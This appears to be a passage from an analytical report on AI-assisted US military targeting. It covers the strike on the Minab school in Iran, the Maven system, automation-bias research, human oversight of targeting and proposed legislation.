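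Twelve minutes may be enough to confirm that a radar station is still where it was last week, but is probably too short to work out who uses an unfamiliar building. The approving officer could do little more in 17 seconds than read the target's name.

In practice, staffs can work around these limits. Commanders can delegate approvals, a single review can cover several targets at one base, and staff may have vetted much of the first day's list long before the war. Each of these practices saves time but has drawbacks. For example, staff may have spent hours carefully vetting a target years in advance, but they could not have known what the building would later become.

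### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, according to a United Nations fact-finding mission's report summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval installation and had been inside its perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* concludes that guided weapons directly struck the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound.

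President Trump had suggested that Iran might be to blame for the missile strike on an Iranian school. By 11 March, officials were telling reporters that a preliminary US military inquiry had found otherwise (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026; The Intercept, *Pentagon Report*, 2026). US Central Command received the inquiry's findings in April, but an official quoted by KEYT, a Californian television station, said the command needed to examine the case further because the failures went back years.

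Accounts of the death toll differ:

| Source | Reported toll |
|---|---|
| Amnesty International | 156, including more than 120 children |
| UN fact-finding mission, in EconoTimes | 157, including 123 children |
| Bowman and colleagues | at least 165 civilians |
| Air Force Times | at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12 |
| Klare | over 170, mostly students |
| The Intercept | at least 175, most of them children |
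| Iranian state media, in KEYT | 168 children and 14 adults |

The number 168 appears both as a total and as a count of children alone, so somebody may have confused the two. The UN mission's figure of 157 is probably the best available, because it comes from an investigation, separates children from adults, and differs from Amnesty's by one death. However, the mission and Amnesty may share Iranian sources, and a separate UN communication in July mentioned information that at least 168 people had died.

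In nearly every account, outdated US records still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but nobody planning the strike saw the note because the systems were not connected. Just Security cites later reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. Either those were different warnings or one of the accounts is wrong.

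AI's role in the school strike is much less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the paper reported that Claude does not directly create targets. Former officials in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people and the outdated data those people had supplied. In May, Klare called AI's role unclear, though he also wrote that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school was placed on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision.

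In the autumn, Bloomberg published an investigation based partly on accounts from people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes, they told Bloomberg that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in such recommendations. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said on 23 October that he believed a person made the final decision. The Pentagon had still not published its findings.

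According to Bloomberg's sources, the database was wrong before Maven used it, Maven repeated the mistake as a recommendation, and people who trusted the recommendation did not look further. If they are right, "human error" and "AI error" are both poor descriptions of what happened.

More time might have helped. Semafor notes that public information showed a school on the base and that newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared those images with older ones, and someone had to decide to do that on a day when the target list had about 1,000 entries. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions.

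The Pentagon had also lost many of the people who might have asked for the comparison. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike. According to Air Force Times, Politico reported that Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one and the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90%. ProPublica interviewed Bryant, a targeting specialist and former adviser at the centre who had lost his post in cuts the previous spring. Although unrelated to AI, these cuts left fewer people to question the software's output.

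### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Manson told GZERO Media about an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but came to trust the system, and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". The targeter's case shows how someone can keep every formal power but stop using it, though one case can't show how common this is.

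Experiments show the same tendency. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had students and online volunteers play the operator of an armed drone. The participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then identified one from memory and decided whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion, and the participants could change their answer. The experimenters had warned them that the robot might be wrong, and its advice was random. When the robot disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

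The images appeared so quickly that participants must have been unsure of many of their first answers, and it is reasonable to defer to an adviser when unsure. The participants were also not soldiers. A staff with twelve minutes and a full folder on each target should do better. But a staff short of time would be unsure more often, and Holbrook's participants deferred when they were unsure.

Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested a larger group in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with suggestions from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory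 course could leave them more trusting of AI than no course at all.

Opinio Juris points out that model evaluations reveal little about how people use a system under time pressure and within a chain of command. Many language models are optimised to keep users engaged, which can encourage users to defer to them. A model could therefore pass every accuracy test and still make the staff who use it less careful.

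The revised doctrine reportedly recognises the danger, and the fragment that Wondrasek quotes warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". Taken literally, the warning covers only over-reliance when nobody is overseeing the AI, whereas automation bias occurs when the person overseeing it trusts it too much. The missing paragraph around the phrase may deal with this. The doctrine also reportedly aims to speed up operations, and officers who have to satisfy both passages will find speed much easier to measure than reliance.

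### What commanders and analysts reply

Commanders reject the idea that their authority is nominal. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the standard is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Central Command, said a commander will ultimately answer for a strike, "not a machine or a software engineer".

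The responsibility Gibson describes gives commanders a strong motive to check, but it doesn't give them the time or photographs they need to do so before a strike. Outsiders also have trouble confirming the assurances. Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS he was confident that a person is in the loop for strikes, in an article headlined *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*.

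A stronger reply is that AI can give a monitor more information. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled that his staff left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts to process it. Software that found the 2019 note about Minab and showed it to a planner would have improved human control. Software could also compare old and new satellite images of every site on a list and flag the sites where a wall had appeared.

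Bloomberg reported that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Much depends on how commanders use the time saved. Their staff could check the same number of targets more carefully, or approve many more with the same care or less. Just Security reports that the first day's total was ten times what the military could process before Maven, which suggests that much of the time saved was used to process more targets.

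People made such mistakes long before AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had placed a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong address and the databases meant to catch the error still listed the embassy at its old address. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The ship's computer had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members under pressure reported that it was descending, so more trust in the machine might have saved the passengers.

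These cases refute the idea that removing AI would make targeting safe, but they don't show that adding it has helped. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. According to its title, harm rose, but that doesn't prove that Maven caused the rise. The database fault in Belgrade led to a strike on one wrong building. If the same fault affected one target in a hundred, a campaign of 13,000 strikes would hit 130 wrong targets unless somebody caught the errors.

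Others accept the risk and propose ways to manage it. Paul Lushenko, a scholar of drone warfare, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that tools like Maven have been strong assets but need guidelines from civilian overseers, military culture and the technology itself. Ukrainian drone makers told Military Times, in the article Air Force Times carried, that they leave the final strike decision to an operator. One of them, Ihor Matviyuk, favours more autonomy in general and blames Minab on the data and how close the base was to the school.

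ARI suggests giving humans at least five seconds to make a decision, and warns that automation bias is worst where speed matters most. That minimum might help a ship's crew facing incoming missiles, but it would change nothing for a list of buildings, since even the hurried officer in the last row of the illustration has 17 seconds.

Interfaces could do more, such as showing the age of every image or making reviewers record their own view before they see the software's result. Supervisors could add known false targets to a list during exercises and count how many the staff rejected. They could also compare the rejection rate with the software's error rate. If a system is wrong one time in five and its users accept 99 proposals in 100, they are not checking it. The Pentagon doesn't publish either rate for Maven's target proposals, so neither Cooper's assurance nor the critics' suspicion can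 be tested.

### The Washington hearing of September 2026

On 16 September, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. This was very probably the session announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, an undated notice from the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. The commission is a bipartisan House body that holds hearings but cannot take up legislation.

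The hearing notice lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics think than of how US staffs work.

The commission also entered into the record Yuval Abraham's 2024 article for +972 Magazine about Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that they often spent about 20 seconds on a person the system had marked before authorising a strike. The Israeli military disputed his account. If his account is accurate, a person approved each strike, but software did most of the work of choosing targets.

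A House bill from July would address this problem more directly than a rule about keeping humans in the loop. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. In Minab, a recent photograph or the school's website would have met that standard. The old database might have met it too, since people had compiled it, so the rule would also need to specify how recent the second source must be.

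Such a rule would be hard to enforce without better records. When campaigners asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon replied that it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. If a military can't determine afterwards whether software proposed a target, it also can't establish whether anyone checked the proposal.
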